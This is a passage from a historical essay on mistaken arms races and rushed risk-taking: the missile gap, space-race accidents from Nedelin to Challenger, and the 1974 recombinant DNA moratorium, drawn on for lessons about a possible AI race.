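The RAND analysts gave up money by turning down pensions, which is good evidence that they were sincere but not that the missiles existed. They criticised each other bluntly, which Ellsberg loved about RAND, but they all took the size of the threat from the same secret estimates. When those estimates were discredited, he wrote, so were nearly all the classified studies he had read or worked on.

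### Counting the missiles

In 1960, the agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have ready to fire in mid-1961. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum from May 1961, records each agency's forecast. The two joint estimates of 1961 show how the figures fell.

| Agency | Forecast in 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|
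| CIA (joint estimate in 1961) | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | "a few" | 10–25 |
| State Department | – | 75–125 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | at least 120 | about 50 |

In June the analysts still had no confirmed launch site outside the test range, so they reasoned from what the Soviets could build. One large factory could turn out 10 to 15 missiles a month, which would make 200 to 300 by mid-1961, including some for tests and space launches. Their estimate of the number actually in place relied heavily on "our sense of the tempo of the program".

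The Army and Navy thought that a long search without even one probable site meant there was little to find. The Air Force blamed Soviet secrecy. It suspected about twenty areas besides the six where it considered the evidence reasonably good, and said that if some of these proved wrong, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". By this reasoning, no failed search could count against its estimate. The Air Force also stood to operate the missiles that a high estimate would justify. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had a motive to estimate low, but they were much closer to the truth.

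The State Department's intelligence chief gave a better reason for including a high number. He thought 200 launchers much less likely than 100, but wanted 200 in the estimate because a president needs to know the worst that the evidence allows. This is sound advice as long as no one mistakes the worst case for the best guess.

American spy satellites settled the argument. They had begun returning film in August 1960, and by the following summer the intelligence agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. Gresham, in a popular history, also credits Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West. The declassified text of the new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), still leaves out passages about how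 the agencies obtained the information.

Ellsberg remembered this estimate as showing four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk in the north, against about forty American ones. Belfield repeats the figure and attributes it to the estimate of 7 June. But the June estimate was 50 to 100 launchers. The drastic cut, to between 10 and 25, came in a second estimate, which Office of the Historian's *September 1961* dates to 21 September. The low end of that range allows for a "token" salvo from a few launchers at the test range and perhaps Plesetsk, so four may be close to the number the analysts could identify, but they estimated at least 10. If the figure of forty is right, the American lead was between 1.6 to one and four to one, rather than the ten to one that Ellsberg's numbers imply.

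The correction hardly changes the conclusion, because even 25 launchers were only a quarter of the number that would have given the Soviets a moderate chance against the bomber bases. But the September estimate also confirmed that the Soviets did have 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most of these were within reach of Western Europe, but their missiles could not reach the United States from where they stood.

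### What the Soviets had decided

The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon. It weighed more than 200 tonnes, about twice as much as the American Atlas, and crews could move it long distances only by rail. Each missile needed at least five large tank cars of fuel, which the crew could not store in the missile. The September estimate concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few and to continue developing a smaller successor.

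Ellsberg argued that because the Soviets had passed up their only chance of a disarming strike, they could not be pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, since a government that wanted such a strike might also have declined to build hundreds of clumsy rockets. The analysts still thought in September that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable, and they forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The Americans had wrongly believed they were in a race, since the Soviets were not rushing to build ICBMs, but the Soviets had not given up on them.

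The June estimate had already noted that the Soviets were testing missiles at a deliberate pace, not on a "crash" basis. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried hard to hide this. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while his government moved equipment at night and invented false postal addresses for missile crews. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* adds that Khrushchev's reorganisation of the armed forces from 1956, which cut the army, looked like preparation for an all-out drive for bombers and missiles.

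### Why the build-up continued

The United States was already developing ICBMs before Sputnik, so fear of the gap can at most have sped up the work. Belfield suggests it brought the missiles forward by about five years, a guess based on when the Soviets began their own build-up.

The effect on Khrushchev is better documented. Lebow and Stein (1995), in *Deterrence and the Cold War*, drew on newly declassified documents and interviews with officials from both sides. They found that Khrushchev's threats and false claims of superiority prompted President John F. Kennedy to enlarge and speed up the American programme. That build-up, along with American missiles in Turkey and public claims of American superiority, made Soviet leaders feel less safe and contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three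 and even, a risk shared by hundreds of millions of people who had not been consulted.

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made one of those claims of superiority in a speech on 21 October 1961, making it plain that Washington knew there was no gap. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and Belfield argues that Khrushchev took the speech as a humiliating reply. On 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke, although Belfield presents it as a response to the speech.

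The September estimate did not stop the American build-up. Lebow and Stein note that five years or more commonly pass between the decision to develop a weapon and its deployment, so the missiles ordered in fear had yet to arrive. The forecast for 1963 also gave officials a reason to continue. According to Gresham, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to match the new American force to the Soviet one, while the head of the bomber command pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually built about a thousand, eight times the highest Soviet total that the September estimate forecast for mid-1963, although the Minutemen took several more years to arrive.

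Politics may also have mattered, because Kennedy had used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. It is still unclear how much he believed in it.

### How secrecy protected the error

The forecasts of 1958 were secret, so outsiders could not check them, and insiders trusted them partly because of the secrecy. Ellsberg later wrote, "My clearances had been my undoing." Only people with clearances heard the Army's and Navy's doubts, and the other agencies outvoted the two services.

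The government gave the 1961 correction a classification above Top Secret, and Belfield argues that this kept the myth alive. It may have done so within the government. A cover note to a later estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* from 1963, forbids readers to reveal even that the document exists. Yet Gilpatric gave his speech a month after the September estimate, so most of the harm from secrecy came in the preceding four years. Some of the secrecy was also justified, since the Soviets could have hidden their sites better if they had known what the satellites could see.

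### Belfield's three lessons

In 2022, Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies catastrophic risks, wrote about the missile gap and the atomic bomb together because he feared that AI researchers would make the same mistake. They might believe that a dangerous rival was close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They would then call for a sprint and join it. If the rival was not sprinting, they would only have brought the danger closer.

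He drew three lessons. People should check that they are in a race before they call for a sprint, by tracking signs such as a rival's spending, computing power and leading researchers. They should be wary of claims that the proof is secret. And experts should not give up their power too easily, because a sprint needs their support to start and their labour to succeed.

A commenter objected to the last of these, arguing that Szilárd and the others had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he meant experts should not join a campaign just because it looks unstoppable, and should be ready to leave when the reason for the work disappears, as Rotblat did. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant, Fermi and Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb, but according to Belfield they kept working on it after losing the argument. Ellsberg thought the only person to quit over it was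 his father, who designed factories and kept his reasons to himself.

Belfield offers two more examples of mistaken races. From 1954 to 1957 American estimates put the number of Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviets had about 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in total, and design flaws kept even those from reaching the continental United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for this reason it secretly ran the largest bioweapons programme in history. President Richard Nixon had publicly and truthfully announced the end of the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders did not act on the announcement, so better information helps only if the other side believes it.

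### What the critics said

Several readers of Belfield's post thought he had been too hard on the people who raced, and one wrote that he was judging them with hindsight. Anyone unsure about a hostile rival has to weigh how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate it, and after Sputnik the Soviets seemed poised to dominate in rockets. Khrushchev's conduct supports the readers' view. The American Interest (2018) describes how he used his new missiles to try to force the West out of Berlin, and then put others in Cuba. He took these risks while his missile force was weak, and might well have taken bigger ones had it been strong.

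Belfield agreed that acting on the fear of a missile gap was defensible from about 1957 to 1959, but he was troubled that the build-up continued after the truth came out. By June 1961 the case for the fear was already much weaker, because the Army and Navy had looked at the same evidence as everyone else and found only "a few" launchers.

The United States could also guard against a surprise attack without racing to build missiles, by making its bombers harder to destroy on the ground. The Air Force had begun to keep some bombers in the air and disperse others, which, according to the June estimate, tended to offset a Soviet ability to destroy the bases. These measures made sense whether the Soviets had four missiles or two hundred, although they could not have protected the cities.

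Another reader complained that Belfield had picked two cases that supported his view and mentioned the opposite cases only in passing. For instance, American officials had thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets had one four years after Hiroshima. Belfield conceded that his examples could not show which error is more common. He had meant them as a warning to stop and check. He suspected that overestimates are more common, because fearful people err on the side of caution and armed forces get funding by stressing threats, but he wanted someone to research the question.

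A later case fits his suspicion. In the 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could destroy most American missiles on the ground. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, Podvig used Soviet archives to show that American intelligence had greatly overestimated the accuracy of the Soviet missiles. The Soviets could not have carried out a successful first strike and probably never tried to acquire the means. But this case involves the same two countries and many of the same agencies, so it adds less support than an independent case would.

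### Whether states act on a window

Those who feared the missile gap assumed that the Soviets would use an advantage if they had one. In a 1984 article, *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow compared historical cases and found that states seldom exploit such advantages. He argued there and in later work that leaders usually resort to force because they feel threatened at home or abroad, sometimes even when the military balance is against them. If he is right, even two hundred Soviet missiles in 1961 would probably not have been enough on their own to lead to an attack.

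Three years later, Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* pointed out a limit to this finding. Lebow had mainly compared cases in which a state enjoyed a favourable balance, and had paid less attention to states that expected to become weaker. Levy argued that fear of decline can itself push leaders towards war. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, which Lebow and Stein describe, fits both accounts. President Anwar Sadat knew that Egypt was the weaker side, but he was under intense pressure at home to recover the Sinai. He also expected the balance to get worse, and Israel's purchase of new aircraft persuaded him to attack sooner.

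Levy's argument is more relevant to decisive-moment beliefs, because people who hold them usually fear falling behind. During the missile gap years, the Americans had this fear at least as much as the Soviets did. The American Interest notes that fear of being overtaken sometimes led American leaders to consider risky policies of their own.

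## The race to the Moon, 1960–1968

Americans feared the rocket that launched Sputnik as a weapon, and the satellite raised the standing of Soviet science around the world. Both governments came to think that whoever was first in space would win over world opinion, perhaps for good. Both risked people's lives to be first, and three American astronauts and a Soviet cosmonaut died within three months in 1967.

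### Choosing a race that America could win

At first, President Kennedy did not want to hurry to the Moon. American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* describes how he rejected a much larger space programme early in 1961 and approved only a modest increase for big rockets. On 12 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Even then, according to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Kennedy hesitated over a Moon landing because it would cost more than $20 billion. Then an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs.

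In *Memorandum for Vice President*, dated 20 April, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space project "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked whether people were working 24 hours a day and, if not, why not. He did not ask what a landing would be good for or how dangerous it would be.

Johnson (1961) replied eight days later with *Evaluation of Space Program*, which stated almost all of the belief in a decisive moment. He argued that other nations would side with the country they expected to be "the winner in the long run", and that without a strong effort now, the Soviet lead in influence over "men's minds" would soon grow so large that "we will not be able to catch up". He gave no evidence for this. He listed the generals, engineers, officials and businessmen he had consulted, including the head of a television network, but named nobody from the State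 Department, whose staff might have known what people abroad thought.

The engineers did have evidence about the rockets. Wernher von Braun, who ran the rocket centre of NASA, the American space agency, used it to explain which race to choose in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961). He thought the Soviets could put a small laboratory in orbit that year, so America would probably lose that race. A Moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, and neither side had it. He therefore saw "an excellent chance" of landing first, in 1967 or 1968. Kennedy proposed this goal to Congress on 25 May 1961, with the end of the decade as the deadline.

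The men who wanted to hurry had thought about safety from the start. Von Braun wanted measures that Americans had previously accepted only in a national emergency, but he advised against a third daily shift because tired people make dangerous mistakes. Johnson's memo also called for "every practical precaution" to protect the crews.

*Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), a history based largely on Russian sources, dates the Soviet commitment to a Moon landing to August 1964, three years after the American one. Khrushchev cared more about missiles and money than about a landing. But the Soviets did race hard to put the first person and the first crew of three in space, and Americans could easily take these flights for steps towards the Moon.

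Johnson's claim about permanence also looks doubtful. Americans landed on the Moon only eight years after Gagarin's flight, and Siddiqi observes that American historians remembered Gagarin mainly as a reason for going there. Johnson could have answered that America caught up because it made the effort he asked for. But if one landing could undo the effect of Sputnik and Gagarin, being first in space had not permanently settled world opinion.

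### The Nedelin explosion, October 1960

The worst accident of these years involved a missile, the R-16, and happened before Gagarin flew. Mikhail Yangel had designed the R-16 to replace the clumsy first Soviet ICBM. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, chaired the commission in charge of its first launch. Smithsonian magazine, drawing on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the launch was due in July 1961 until Nedelin moved it up to no later than 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

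On 23 October technicians sent a command to burst membranes that kept propellant out of the second stage's engine lines. Because of a fault in the control panel, membranes in the first stage burst instead. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* explains that the fuelled rocket could then stand on the pad for no more than two days. Nobody had a procedure for draining it, and the corrosive propellants would have made it unusable for another attempt anyway. Rather than lose the missile, the commission ordered it repaired while it was still full of toxic liquids that ignite on contact with each other.

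Half an hour before the planned launch on 24 October, about 200 people were still near the pad. According to Siddiqi, Nedelin scoffed at suggestions that he should leave and asked, "Am I not an officer?" Then a stray command started the second-stage engine, which burned through the tanks below. The control system had no circuit to block such a command. Siddiqi puts the death toll at 126, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. Nedelin was among the dead. Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

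Nedelin could have avoided all this by sacrificing one missile and a few weeks. The anniversary was an arbitrary deadline, and no American attack depended on it. He imposed the risk on soldiers who could not easily refuse, but he also took it himself by sitting close to the rocket. Sharing the danger fully did not make him more careful, although people often suggest it would have that effect on decision-makers.

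The haste did not even save time. The Soviet government had planned to send a person into space that December. Many of the same organisations were also working on the spacecraft, and more than two weeks passed before they resumed active work on it. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and kept to that story until 1989.

### Voskhod 1, October 1964

By early 1964 Soviet officials knew that American astronauts would soon fly in pairs, in a new spacecraft called Gemini. The Soviet answer, Soyuz, would not be ready in time. In February Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, was ordered to fit three people into Vostok, the one-seat capsule that Gagarin had used.

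Nobody knows for certain who gave the order. Several of Korolev's colleagues blamed Khrushchev, but Khrushchev's son said the idea was Korolev's, and Siddiqi thinks the case against Khrushchev is not fully convincing. Nikolai Kamanin, the general who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he had never seen Korolev so bewildered. But Korolev also badly wanted to stay ahead of the Americans.

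Korolev's engineers told him the plan was unsafe and that they should wait for Soyuz. One of them, Konstantin Feoktistov, recalled that Korolev won them over by promising a seat to an engineer, "a very seductive offer". They produced sketches within days, and Feoktistov got the seat.

Three men in spacesuits would not fit, so the crew flew in ordinary clothes and would have died if the cabin had lost its air. There was no room for ejection seats either. The rocket meant to pull the capsule away from a failing launcher was not ready, so there was no way to save the crew during roughly the first half-minute of flight. The design plan called rescue in this period "difficult", and Siddiqi comments that "impossible" would have been more accurate. In August Kamanin listed these faults in his diary and added that there was too little air, water and food for the men to wait in orbit until the capsule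 came down by itself.

On 6 September engineers dropped a capsule from an aircraft to test the new landing system. The parachute hatch jammed and the capsule smashed. They redesigned the faulty circuit, made a successful drop on 5 October and flew an uncrewed Voskhod the next day. On 12 October Feoktistov, the pilot Vladimir Komarov and a young doctor, Boris Yegorov, went into orbit, and they landed safely a day later. Korolev asked whether the crew had really come back "without a single scratch".

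Korolev's team had done real work on the parachute, so they had not rushed blindly. But they accepted flying without an escape system or spacesuits only to put three men in the capsule before the Americans flew two. Feoktistov consented and understood the danger as well as almost anyone, but Yegorov had only about four months' training. The crew's safe return does not make the decision a good one, just as a safe landing would not vindicate Häggström's taxi driver.

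Voskhod was also a poor strategy for winning the race. Siddiqi argues that it derailed the Soviet crewed programme for about two years, while Soyuz waited. It also gave the Americans a false idea of Soviet capabilities. RussianSpaceWeb quotes an American official who reportedly called Voskhod the prototype of a "space cruiser". Chertok, who had worked on Voskhod, wrote that he and his colleagues wished this were true.

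### The Apollo 1 fire, January 1967

NASA planned to fly the first crew of Apollo, its Moon programme, in February 1967. On 27 January, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee lay in their spacecraft on the launch pad for a rehearsal. The rocket held no fuel, so nobody had classed the test as hazardous.

The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. That is more than five times as much oxygen as in ordinary air, enough to make materials that normally smoulder burst into fierce flames. A fire broke out and spread through the cabin in seconds. The inner hatch opened inwards, and the rising pressure held it shut. By the time rescuers got it open, it was too late to revive the three men.

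A review board took the spacecraft apart and reported on 5 April. It never identified what had started the fire. As BTW Media summarises the findings, the board blamed six conditions:

- a sealed cabin filled with oxygen under pressure
- large amounts of material that could burn
- vulnerable electrical wiring
- vulnerable pipes carrying a flammable, corrosive coolant
- inadequate means for the crew to escape
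- inadequate provision for rescue and medical help

In NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the board added that a quick exit would help only on the ground. A crew on the way to the Moon could not get out, so NASA had to make the cabin much less likely to burn.

Researchers had already documented the danger of fire in pure oxygen. A Senate committee found that NASA and its contractor were nonetheless "completely unprepared". It blamed NASA's long run of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen, which had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

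The programme was in a hurry to meet Kennedy's deadline, but NASA had also used pure oxygen for years without a fire, and that experience explains the missing precautions at least as well as urgency does. There is some evidence that schedules mattered. On 1 February George Low, a senior manager in Houston, restricted uncrewed tests with pressurised oxygen. His message, reproduced in Apollo Explorer, still allowed exceptions for "urgent programmatic schedules", but only with the approval of the centre's director.

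The astronauts had agreed to the dangers of spaceflight, but they had little reason to think that a rehearsal on an unfuelled rocket could kill them. The engineers could have discovered the danger beforehand by testing how the cabin burned, as they did after the fire. The decision to run the rehearsal therefore fits the definition of a reckless risk, even though nobody involved seems to have thought of it as a gamble.

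### Soyuz 1, April 1967

The Soviet Union had not flown a crew since March 1965, and in that time the Americans had flown ten. Soviet leaders wanted to recover the lead, and the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution was due in November. Komarov was to go up alone in Soyuz 1 and meet a second Soyuz, from which two cosmonauts would cross to his ship through open space.

Siddiqi's history, which NASA published, documents the state of the spacecraft in 1966. Engineers had planned to check the first flight model in thirty days, but they took four months and found 2,123 defects. Two of seven parachute drops failed. Kamanin wrote that August that the parachute system was worse than the one on Vostok. Meanwhile, a deputy minister held a meeting in the assembly shop every morning and signed bonuses for people who sped up the work. Engineers then attempted three uncrewed test flights, and none went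 to plan.

Komarov took off on 23 April. After one solar panel failed to open, controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him to return. His parachutes failed, and he died when the capsule hit the ground on 24 April. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Soviet press said only that the lines of the main parachute had twisted, and the government kept the details secret for decades.

The best-known rumour about Komarov's death comes from *Starman*, a 2011 book by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. In their account, Komarov knew he would die but flew anyway because his replacement would have been his friend Gagarin. Gagarin was in fact his backup, but Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians consider most of the story grossly inaccurate. The journalist Robert Krulwich, who had spread it, later accepted that it contained errors.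 Gizmodo adds that Doran and Bizony may never have met the KGB man who was supposedly their source. It also quotes Siddiqi's objection that the plan for two ships to meet dated from 1965 and was not a stunt invented by Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor.

Officials put a man in a spacecraft that had never completed a test flight without problems, and they had known for months that its parachutes were unreliable. There is no good evidence that anyone expected him to die. They could have flown another uncrewed test first, which would probably have delayed them by a few months.

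### The pause in both countries

After the two accidents, both sides stopped flying crews. NASA resumed after more than twenty months, with Apollo 7 in October 1968, and the Soviet Union resumed two weeks later. In its response to the board, NASA (1968) described a review of the whole Apollo programme and its management. Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and pipes, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad.

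NASA stopped crewed flights for twenty months and still met Kennedy's deadline, though in January 1967 many people there would have said they could not spare that much time. They were partly lucky, since they did not know that the Soviets would soon have to stop too. But engineers also used the time to work on the rocket and the lunar lander, neither of which was ready.

### Apollo 8, December 1968

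The Saturn V, the rocket that would carry crews to the Moon, made its second uncrewed flight, Apollo 6, in April 1968. It shook violently along its length, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart. NASA had planned a third uncrewed flight, but according to the agency, the programme's director, Samuel Phillips, recommended within three weeks that the next Saturn V carry a crew. James Webb, NASA's head, agreed on condition that the flight would be uncrewed if engineers could not fix the faults in time.

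That crew was to test the lunar lander in orbit around the Earth, but by summer the lander was badly late. In August Low, by then the manager of the Apollo spacecraft programme, proposed sending the crew to orbit the Moon without it. According to Apollo Explorer, he reasoned that NASA could land within the decade only if this rocket flew in 1968.

Soviet plans may have mattered as well. American intelligence had warned that a Soviet crew might soon fly around the Moon. In September an uncrewed Soviet craft, Zond 5, made the trip, and NASA acknowledges that the flight may have added to the pressure. But the lander's delay is enough to explain Low's proposal, which he made a month before Zond 5 flew, though Zimmerman, in *Genesis*, treats the Zond programme as the cause. The Soviets were also further from a crewed flight than they seemed, since the next craft, Zond 6, lost its cabin air in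 November.

NASA's deputy head, Thomas Paine, asked each centre for its view. According to NASA, von Braun answered that since they had already decided to put a crew on the rocket, it did not matter much whether it went to the Moon. That was true of the launch, but the return added a risk, because the crew depended on a single engine to leave lunar orbit and would die there if it failed.

Managers divided the flight into steps and planned a fallback for each. A mission document reproduced by American Spacecraft shows that the crew could stay in Earth orbit if a check failed before departure, turn back early in the trip, or swing around the Moon without entering orbit. Webb also insisted on seeing the results of Apollo 7 first. According to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, the engine fired eight times on that flight without a fault. This was encouraging but not conclusive,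 since an engine that failed one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of passing eight firings. NASA also had evidence from years of ground tests.

Frank Borman, James Lovell and William Anders left on 21 December, orbited the Moon ten times and came home safely. Like Voskhod 1, Apollo 8 was a dangerous flight that ended well, and its crew had accepted the danger. They were unusually well informed, because Borman had sat on the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire. But Feoktistov had also understood his spacecraft when he flew on Voskhod 1, so the crew's consent alone doesn't make Apollo 8 the better decision.

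Apollo 8 was a large risk, but not a reckless one by the definition used for the other cases. Korolev's team had removed safety equipment to make room for a publicity feat, whereas NASA added escape options, waited for the results of Apollo 7 and was prepared to cancel the flight. Apollo 8 also tested navigation and communication at lunar distances, which any landing would need.

There are still serious objections to sending Apollo 8 to the Moon. The rocket had malfunctioned on its previous flight, and NASA skipped an uncrewed test of the repairs, so they were first tested in flight with three people on board. The crew also had no lander, which would have given them a second engine and a spare supply of air. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on the way to the Moon in 1970, the crew survived by using their lander as a lifeboat, so the same explosion on Apollo 8 would have killed everyone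 on board.

The time saved may also have been less than Low expected. The next three flights, ending with the landing in July 1969, were two months apart. One more flight at that pace would have moved the landing to September, still within the decade. Low could not have known in August 1968 that the lander would be ready by March 1969. But everyone Paine asked worked for NASA and wanted to meet the deadline, and nobody outside the agency had the job of asking whether meeting it was worth the risk.

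### A panel that could only advise

According to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, reporters charged after the fire that the full story would never come out, because most members of the review board were NASA employees. The board criticized NASA harshly, but it existed only to explain one accident, so Congress created a permanent body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel.

Under the law, as reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 USC 2477*, NASA's own head appoints up to nine members to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel for six years. They review safety studies and plans "referred to" them and report on hazards to NASA and Congress. NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* describes their task as advising and making recommendations. They have access and expertise but no authority to delay a launch, so the panel is only a partial outside check. The same question of authority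 arises for outside evaluators in AI companies.

Advice can still work if Congress or the public acts on it. In 2003, however, investigators of the space shuttle Columbia's loss called NASA's safety panel ineffective, and Universe Today's *NASA Safety Panel Resigns* reports that all nine members resigned. The new panel had no more power than the old one, but it was more independent. Flight International reports that none of its members had ever worked for NASA and that they could set their own agenda.

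### Challenger, January 1986

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Moon race was long over by then. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, but nobody thought the future depended on flying that morning.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets. Hond (2025) recounts in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that in the hours before launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold could make the seals fail. The engineers did not have enough data to convince NASA's managers, and nobody told the crew about the argument. In effect, the managers were asking for proof that the launch was unsafe, when they should have wanted proof that it was safe.

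In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time, they looked for the cause, made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty, and saw the next shuttle return. They gradually came to treat damage that the original design did not allow as normal, and judged new damage against the old damage instead of against the design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

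AHRQ (2005), an American health research agency, summarises her as adding two causes to the schedule: groups did not share what they knew, and people habitually explained away unwelcome test results. Both can happen without a rival or a closing window of opportunity.

The Challenger launch was reckless in the sense used here, because the danger was large, the assessment was poor and the crew had no chance to object. Recklessness therefore doesn't require belief in a decisive moment, and finding that belief among the people involved in a disaster doesn't prove that it was the cause. There is direct evidence that it led to risks with the R-16 and Voskhod 1, where people gave up particular precautions to meet a date or beat a rival. The Apollo 1 fire looks more like Challenger, because years of success had made a known hazard seem safe. Congress created a safety panel after that fire, which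 was still operating in 1986 but had no power to stop the Challenger launch.

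## The gene-splicing moratorium and the insulin race, 1974–1978

In 1974 a group of American biologists stopped some of their own experiments because of a danger they could describe but not measure. No one had yet been harmed, whereas NASA and the Soviet Union had stopped flying crews in 1967 because people had died. Within three years some of the same biologists were racing to copy the gene for insulin, and one laboratory broke the safety rules that had resulted from the pause.

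The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes in the combined molecule copies it whenever it divides, and may also make the protein that the added DNA codes for.

### A pause before any accident

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course in 1971, her instructor Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, fearing that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment.

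By the end of 1973 the technique had become much easier. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had joined pieces of bacterial DNA and copied them in E. coli. Berg's student John Morrow then worked with them to copy frog genes the same way. If bacteria could copy a frog's genes, they could probably copy the gene for a human hormone, or for a toxin.

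In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to molecules that can copy themselves in bacteria. The eleven signers wanted caution, but not a halt, in work with other animal DNA. The moratorium was to last until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer, who both signed, were among the people best placed to do the experiments they had agreed to put off.

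Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no precedent for the moratorium since 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The biologists went further by stopping the work, which the physicists had continued without publishing their results. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. The physician and policy researcher Robert Cook-Deegan also knew of no violations when he reviewed the history for a federal commission (Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*). Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach might have gone unnoticed, but scientists had little to gain from a result they could not publish.

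### From Asilomar to the funding rules

The signers had also asked for an international meeting. It opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and lasted three and a half days. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen of those invited were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

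The participants decided that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, changed their clothes, showered on the way out and filtered or burned the exhaust air. The participants trusted biological barriers more than these physical ones. The biological barriers were bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and carrier molecules that could not easily move to other bacteria. The participants ruled out a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes. They expected to revise the levels up or down as they learned more.

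On the day the conference ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, adopted the draft statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976 that specified which laboratories and carrier molecules scientists could use for each type of experiment. Nobody could use a new carrier until the NIH had certified it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that each institution that took NIH money had to set up a biosafety committee. A laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants, but a company that took no federal money did not have to follow them.

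### The race for the insulin gene

Diabetics at that time injected insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria that carried the human gene might make unlimited human insulin. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* describes how fears of an insulin shortage softened official opposition to gene splicing. Researchers therefore had a humane reason to hurry, as well as the prospect of a patent and scientific fame.

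William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one team at UCSF, Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard, and Boyer had founded a company, Genentech, in April 1976. Ordinary scientific rivalry explains most of the race. The opportunity really was limited, since only one group could be first, but nobody needed to believe that the world would suffer if another laboratory won. The losers would miss a prize or a patent, but diabetics would still get their insulin.

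The competitors worked around the clock, while the NIH committee met four times a year. The NIH office that handled the rules was by its own admission "desperately understaffed", and laboratories often heard of its decisions by phone. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who thought that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

### The breach in San Francisco

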